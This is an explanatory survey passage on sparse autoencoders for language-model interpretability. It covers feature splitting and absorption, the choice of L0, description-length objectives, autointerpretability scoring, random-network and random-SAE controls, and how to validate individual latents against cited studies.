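In the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider SAE had three latents in its place, one each for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. The dog example also explains this feature splitting. Suppose the network has one direction for base64 in general and a perpendicular one for each kind. A latent that merges the general direction with a specific one then has a lower l1 penalty than two separate latents. If the three kinds cover all base64 text, no input requires the general latent, and it disappears from the dictionary.

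Dorrell points out that the l1 objective splits hierarchies whether or not the network uses them, so we can't conclude from splitting that the network has no general representation of base64. He also describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

An SAE with enough latents can merge even independent features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, which again lowers the penalty. Ten colours and ten shapes would take 100 latents instead of 20, so the SAE's width limits how much merging is possible.

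Leask and colleagues define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by inserting latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the narrower SAE lacked, while one that made it worse carried information the narrower SAE already covered. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 768 latents was missing some features altogether. Of the 1,536 latents in a wider SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in it, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

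To test whether latents can be divided, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a wide one. The meta-SAE represented each atom with about four of its 2,304 latents. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E and a few others. A language model shown the descriptions of an atom's parts picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

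This is good evidence that the wide SAE's atoms share parts, but it doesn't show that the parts are more fundamental. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also relies on sparsity to find its parts, so it can merge features for the same reasons as any other SAE. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but their results count against the hope that a wide enough SAE will find them. The dictionary also changes with the random seed, which is further evidence against that hope.

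### Too few latents, or too few active ones

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents to represent them separately. Suppose it has only one latent for all dogs, and one dog in ten is a labrador. Without a penalty or an offset, the atom with the smallest squared error is (0.99, 0.11) in the "dog" and "labrador" directions, instead of (1, 0). The small "labrador" component recovers a little of what the SAE would otherwise miss. This effect, called feature hedging, comes from the reconstruction error and would occur without any sparsity penalty.

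A limit on the number of active latents can have a similar effect even when the dictionary is wide enough. Suppose two perpendicular features each occur alone on 15% of inputs and together on 10%, and an SAE with two latents can activate only one per input. With the true atoms, the SAE loses one feature whenever both occur, and its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the first atom to (0.89, 0.45) makes reconstruction slightly worse when the first feature occurs alone but better when both occur, which lowers the average error to 0.05.

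Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a version of this result and show the effect in larger simulations. In one simulation, the data contained 50 features, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

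The mixing follows the correlations between features. In a smaller simulation, latents took on a positive component of features that often occurred with their own, and a negative component of features that rarely did. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but SAEs that started with a high L0 and came down to the correct value still learned the features, while those that started too low did not fully recover.

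The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between atoms, since mixing tends to make atoms more alike. In their simulations, this average was lowest at the correct L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at identifying known concepts at roughly that L0. They conclude that most SAEs in use, many of which have an L0 below 100, are too sparse.

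The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but the first gives only a rough guide, since the average cosine can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In spelling tests on the same Gemma model, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest single latents at lower values, with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They warned against inferring an optimal L0 from this, because the results varied by letter. A real model may have no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

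### What is particular to l1

Absorption and composition do not depend on the l1 penalty. Merging "dog" into "labrador" also lowers the number of active latents from two to one, so any objective that rewards a low L0 favours it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs as well as in l1 SAEs. However, the l1 penalty falls with every small step towards the merged atom, whereas L0 stays at two until the first latent is completely off.

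The results in *Sparse but Wrong* come from BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, so they apply less directly to l1. In the example with two features that sometimes occur together, a small l1 penalty leaves the true atoms in place, because any other pair of atoms either fails to reconstruct one of the features when it occurs alone or gives a higher l1 norm. The penalty discourages a second active latent but still allows it. With a stronger penalty, correlated features mix slightly under l1 too, as Dorrell notes.

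Replacing the l1 penalty with a limit on L0 removes shrinkage but not absorption, and it adds another source of error if the limit is too low.

### Changing the objective

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and others introduced in 2025, discourage absorption because their inner dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose "dog" is in the inner dictionary and "labrador" is not. If the "dog" latent is off for labradors, the inner reconstruction misses the whole activation, with a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption lowers the l1 penalty by only 0.59λ, so with a small λ it no longer reduces the total loss. However, the inner dictionary is narrow, so it's prone to hedging, and its "dog" atom will tend to shift towards "labrador".

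*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov et al., 2025) uses a similar idea for a different purpose. Its HierarchicalTopK SAE is trained to reconstruct each input from its strongest latent alone, from its two strongest, and so on up to 128. On Gemma-2 2B, the SAE's latents were about as easy to describe at an L0 of 128 as at 32, while those of ordinary TopK SAEs became harder to describe. "Hierarchical" refers to the number of active latents, not to general and specific concepts. For nested features, this objective may even make merging worse, because the merged atom gives the best one-latent reconstruction of a labrador.

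A more basic change is to replace sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to send the codes to someone who already has the dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that the best SAE at a given reconstruction error is the one with the shortest description. Each active latent requires bits for its strength and bits to identify it, and identifying a latent takes more bits in a wider dictionary. Bloom's layer 8 SAE, with 65 active latents out of about 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token.

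If latents are either on or off, the description length per input is the sum of their entropies. The next table compares the criteria for two independent features that each occur on 10% of inputs, and for dogs and labradors, which occur on 10% and 1% of inputs respectively. All the directions are perpendicular.

| Features | Latents | L0 | l1 norm | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A; B | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.938 |
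| Independent | A alone; B alone; both | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.954 |
| Nested | Dog; labrador | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.550 |
| Nested | Other dog; labrador (merged) | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.517 |
| Nested | Dog; labrador, sent only if "dog" is on | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.516 |

For independent features, minimising L0 or l1 favours the extra latent for the combination, while minimising description length correctly excludes it. For nested features, minimising description length also favours absorption. It favours the true features only with a code that uses the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose such a code, which first sends whether the general feature (animal) is present, and sends the specific one (bird) only if it is.

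They tried the criterion on SAEs for images of handwritten digits. At the same reconstruction error, the widest and sparsest SAE learned nearly whole digits, and the narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned line segments that several digits share, which seem the most sensible of the three kinds of feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the criterion is hard to use for choosing L0 at a fixed width, because it can only compare SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error.

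### Reading split and dense latents

A latent that isn't one of the network's basic features can still be informative. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE with one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. They don't consider this a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some tasks need the distinction. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

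Absorption may even help reveal hierarchies. In the dog example, the merged latent's encoder responds only to the "labrador" direction, while its atom also contains "dog". This kind of mismatch between encoder and decoder could point to the missing general feature, though Chanin and colleagues caution that it can have other causes.

Xiaoqing Sun and others reported in 2025 that many dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs, come in pairs with opposite atoms in SAEs for Gemma 2, and that the pairs disappear when codes can be negative. Dorrell explains this with a single variable that takes many values along one line. When the l1 penalty is small, the offset that minimizes it is the median, and the SAE needs one latent for the values above the median and another for those below. If more than half the inputs share the lowest value, that value is the median and one latent is enough.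 In both cases, no latent fires on more than half the inputs, which agrees with what Sun and others observed. Although dense latents look like failures of sparsity, such a pair can represent a real variable accurately, but someone who labels the two latents separately would count one variable as two.

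## Whether sparse features are interpretable

Premise 4 is that a sparse decomposition into the right atoms is interpretable. No theorem about minimisers addresses it, because neither the reconstruction error nor the l1 penalty depends on what a person can understand. Evidence for it has to come from examples and experiments.

### What makes a sum readable

A sparse kernel expansion can be very easy to interpret. Suppose f describes pollution along a river and equals 3K(2, ·) + K(7, ·), where K is the exponential kernel and the centres are in kilometres. Pollution then peaks at kilometres 2 and 7, and the first peak is about three times as high. Someone chose the shape of the peaks in advance, and anyone can visit the two places to investigate. An SAE atom, by contrast, is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. We can't interpret it until someone studies the texts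 on which its latent fires or the effect of changing that latent.

Atoms fixed in advance can still be hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a language model's tokens and neurons are also fixed units, and that both work badly as units of explanation. In a syllogism about whether Socrates is mortal, the token "Socrates" is at once a name, the subject of a premise and a logical variable. Zhang and Wang find SAEs attractive because an SAE can learn better units.

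The number of terms in a representation is a poor guide to how interpretable it is. Suppose a kernel expansion has only two centres, both activation vectors from GPT-2. We can look up the texts that produced them, but each text has many properties, and the kernel doesn't show which ones make another text close to it. In a more extreme case, every token in a corpus is assigned at random to one of 1,000 latents. Exactly one latent fires on each token, so L0 is as low as it can be, but the only accurate description of a latent is a list of its tokens.

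A dense expansion, on the other hand, can be simple. Suppose a thousand measurements lie exactly on the line y = 2x, and someone fits them with the kernel K(s, t) = st and a squared penalty. Every measurement with x ≠ 0 gets a nonzero coefficient. But each term is a straight line through the origin, so they add up to a single line with a slope just under 2, which is easy to interpret.

Sparsity keeps an explanation short once its terms mean something. Zhang and Wang list five requirements for a dictionary. Four concern the match between latents and concepts, and the fifth is sparsity, which they justify separately. A dictionary could have exactly one latent for every concept and still activate thousands of latents on a single input, which would make the explanation too long to use.

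### Scores for descriptions

The early evidence that SAE latents are interpretable came from ratings. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both found latents easier to describe than neurons. Both studies used automated scores, and Bricken and colleagues also used human raters.

In automated scoring, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, uses only the description to predict whether the latent fires on other passages. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

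The usual score is much better at testing whether a concept is present when a latent fires than whether the latent fires when the concept is present. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of passages and a latent fires on only half of those. A typical test has 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. Only about one in 200 of the random passages contains the concept, so a perfect judge given a description of the full concept would still score about 99.7%, even though the latent misses half the cases.

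Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent fails to activate on text similar to its known examples. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The failures weren't due to poor imitations, since human raters found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

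About 94% of the well-described latents fired on more than half of the new passages, which is a fairly good result. But Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. The rest fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened, and latents that depend on a long context may well be the more interesting ones.

Whether sparser SAEs have more interpretable latents depends on which of these properties one measures. Balagansky and colleagues found the latents of sparser TopK SAEs easier to describe. Tian and colleagues found that sparser SAEs for the same layer of the same model, Gemma 2 2B, had lower average sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Both results make sense if sparser SAEs have narrower latents, as absorption would produce, since a narrow latent is easier to describe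 but misses more relevant inputs. Balagansky and colleagues removed most of the difference in description scores by changing the training loss, so the number of active latents alone doesn't determine the score.

Averages over latents can also hide differences between them. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs with a harder task, in which the judge had to rank three passages by how strongly they activate a latent. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. The judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The latents with the most weight in a reconstruction were therefore slightly less clear than the others on this task. In most of the GPT-2 small SAEs they examined, a lower L0 also went with more activation in a few dominant latents.

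A good description can also fit many latents equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that human experts had labelled in an earlier study. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. On average, reading a label narrows the 722 latents down to about seven.

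These numbers somewhat exaggerate the problem of shared labels. The labels come from two language models and many layers, and several layers can each have a latent that is correctly labelled as plural nouns. The experts also labelled many latents from the same area of grammar. But some latents share a label within one site. Ten latents at a single site are labelled "she", and nine at a single site are labelled "he". The experts' notes on the plural-noun latents mention narrower conditions such as "algebra contexts", so longer labels would separate some of them. The labels may all be accurate, but a statement such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature here" doesn't identify a specific latent.

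### Networks with random weights

An accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the network learned the thing described, as Bricken and colleagues' SAE for an untrained transformer illustrated. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomized the other weights. In a third, they used the models' original weights from before training.

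The fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the trained network had a clearer advantage in the smaller models. A further control gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, which removed all information about the text, and its scores were close to chance. The scoring method therefore detects something real in the random networks, but it can't be anything those networks learned.

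It is probably the structure of the text. Even with random weights, a network gives the same token the same vector at the input, and a few kinds of token dominate any one passage. Random layers needn't destroy this structure. If an activation is x = Wz for a sparse code z, and a layer multiplies it by a matrix M, the result is

Mx = (MW)z

which has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks with ReLU layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

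In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models latents at every depth responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture learned features in trained models, and this difference suggests that they do. But their result shows that a high average description score is not enough to conclude that the latents are products of learning.

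### SAEs with random parts

Another kind of control randomizes part of the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with known features.

The synthetic data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active on each input. The SAEs had the right number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had an atom with a cosine above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features. This shows that the data contained enough information to identify them, so the other three SAEs failed because of how they train.

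In a second test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. These low percentages overstate the failure, because with the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 59% of all activations. Missing a rare feature adds little to the error, so the training objective does little to push an SAE to learn it.

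The result also depends on the number of features per dimension. Tang and colleagues' benchmark has 1.3 instead of 32, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered most of its features. Korznikov and colleagues show that high explained variance does not guarantee recovery. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE each explained about 89% or 90% of the variance, but the average cosine between each true feature and its closest atom was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

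For real activations, they trained three restricted versions of each SAE:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change. Only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can turn each atom, but only up to 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8) from its random starting direction.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions. The decoder learns, and so do the thresholds above which latents fire.

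The next table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures that latent's accuracy. Causal editing copies latent values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others.

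| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The description score of 0.87 is for the baseline with a soft-frozen decoder.

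That summary takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline reaches all three figures. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The distribution of the frozen decoder's random atoms in the table follows the covariance of real activations, so they aren't wholly random.

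The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, the expected score for an edit with no effect, which fails the first part of the causal test and passes the second. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama 3 8B had collapsed. It explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5, the level of guessing, but its editing score was still 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.554 in the table is therefore only slightly better than no edit, but the soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 is a much more serious challenge.

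How much of a challenge this baseline poses depends on how random its decoder really is. Korznikov and colleagues put the chance that any atom can reach a given feature direction at less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. But an atom can carry useful information about a feature without pointing exactly at it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so turning an atom 37 degrees towards the feature gives it a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, far more than chance would produce. The encoder can also learn when the latent should fire, so this baseline can learn a good deal.

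They also ran stricter versions. When an atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, its cosine with a feature can reach only about 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.681 and probing accuracy to 0.637, still well above 0.5. So these benchmarks give high scores to dictionaries whose atoms cannot lie close to the network's features, and Premise 3 can fail badly even when the scores are high.

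The frozen encoder tests descriptions most directly, because its latents fire according to random directions. It did much worse than the other baseline. Only about 30% of its latents had a description score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training greatly affects whether a latent fires on something describable. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

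### Latents that seem to track reasoning

The right dictionary may not be enough for an informative code, even if every atom has a meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a result about the l1 penalty that illustrates this. They model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The second part stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The dictionary is perfect, with one atom for each of the k perpendicular directions.

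The l1 penalty shrinks each coefficient's magnitude by λ/2 and sets coefficients smaller than that to zero. If a and b are both 1, the cue and the varying part have the same average energy (squared length). The cue's energy is all in one coefficient, but if the varying part's energy is spread over 100 other directions, its typical coefficient is only 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75. The paper's theorem shows that the varying part keeps at most 1.4% of its energy on average, so the code consists almost entirely of the cue.

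This does not prove that reasoning in language models has such a structure, and Ma and colleagues offer the model only as motivation. If reasoning does have this structure, premise 4 needs a further qualification, because the code would be sparse and its atoms correct, but someone reading it would see the word "wait" and little of the reasoning.

They then tested latents that other researchers' methods would select as reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each latent into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became more active, including those with only small effects. In the 14 combinations with full results in the main text, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large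 effect.

They examined 248 of the remaining latents more closely. For each one, they used a language model to generate a hypothesis about what the latent detects and to write texts that could refute the claim that it detects reasoning. Some texts contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the latent, and others paraphrased real reasoning in ways meant not to activate it. None of the 248 latents passed this test. One type of latent responded to openings such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

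The result of zero out of 248 comes from a very strict test. The language model had up to ten tries to find three counterexamples of each kind. Almost any detector has some counterexamples, and the procedure doesn't measure how common they are in normal text. The result does rule out the strong reading of these labels, that the latent fires for reasoning as such. Ma and colleagues note that information about reasoning could still be spread over many latents.

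They also amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B while it answered difficult questions. Accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% on a mathematics competition, and from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% on a set of science questions. Amplification changed the model's behaviour but did not improve its reasoning. Higher scores would not have been conclusive either, because making a model write "wait" more often can raise them.

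### Steering and discovery

Steering, or changing a latent to change the output, is the most visible evidence that SAE latents affect the model's behavior. Peng and colleagues cite the case of Anthropic amplifying a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the chatbot bring the bridge into every conversation. This shows that the latent has an effect that fits its label, but not that an SAE is the best way to get that effect. In a 2025 comparison by Wu and others covering 500 concepts, asking the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than steering with an SAE.

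Kantamneni and others compared classifiers for known concepts on 113 tasks and found that those trained on SAE codes did not outperform those trained on the activations themselves. Peng and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because the code is computed from the activation and so can't contain more information.

They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows the concept in advance. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they compared, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another example, Lindsey and others used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes rhyming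 couplets. The first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains many of the mixed results, though Peng and colleagues don't claim it explains all of them. They mention newer work in which SAEs steer well if someone selects the latents carefully.

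### Validating a single latent

These successes suggest a defence of SAEs that doesn't depend on the four-premise argument. Researchers can use an SAE to find hypotheses and get their evidence from tests. For example, if they think a particular latent represents a planned rhyme, they can check whether it fires at the right time and whether changing it changes the rhyme. If both are true, it doesn't matter whether the training problem was convex or whether another seed would have produced a different dictionary.

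Researchers can test claims about text without relying on the SAE that suggested them. Peng and colleagues point out that once a latent has suggested that headlines about protest attract clicks, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly, without using the latent further. If the latent had missed half the protest headlines, this labeling would reveal it. Claims about what happens inside a language model are harder to separate from the SAE, because researchers observe and change the latent itself.

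The defence is sound, but it applies only to latents that someone has tested well. It gives no reason to trust the thousands of others in the same dictionary, or to think that the dictionary is complete.

An apparent link between a latent and a concept first needs to be tested on fresh data, because searching many latents produces false positives. Testing 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 1,600 false positives on average, even if none of the latents were linked to it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations with one another but no link of their own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. Of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M,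 129 passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations goes too far, because a latent that responds to commas would fail this test but could still detect commas accurately. The guarantee also depends on a Gaussian model of the latents' values, which only roughly fits values that are often exactly zero. But the underlying point holds for any search through a large dictionary, and held-out data would serve the same purpose as the test.

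The held-out texts should include cases chosen to expose a wrong label. For a supposed deception latent, these would include paraphrases of deceptive passages that avoid the typical words, to measure sensitivity, and honest passages that contain them. Most of Ma and colleagues' candidates failed on text of the second kind. McCann proposes also comparing the latent with its closest neighbours. The judge must use the description to tell passages that activate only this latent from passages that activate only a similar one. A label that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

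Interventions are needed to show that a latent's effect fits its label, because a label based only on when the latent fires can be a poor guide to its effect. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times but only seven times together, so they look like separate features. But their atoms have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either atom to the activations where neither latent was active made the model more likely to continue with "aim", by almost the same amount. To check that not just any added vector would do this, Zhang and Wang compared the pair with other pairs of latents whose atoms were less alike.

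Random controls show how much of a result the method would have produced anyway. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new SAE on the same data, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. For claims about what a network has learned, the control is a network with random weights. Trained networks can do clearly better than this control when the test uses variables that researchers know independently. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study by Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted meaningful game structure much better from a trained network than from one with random weights.
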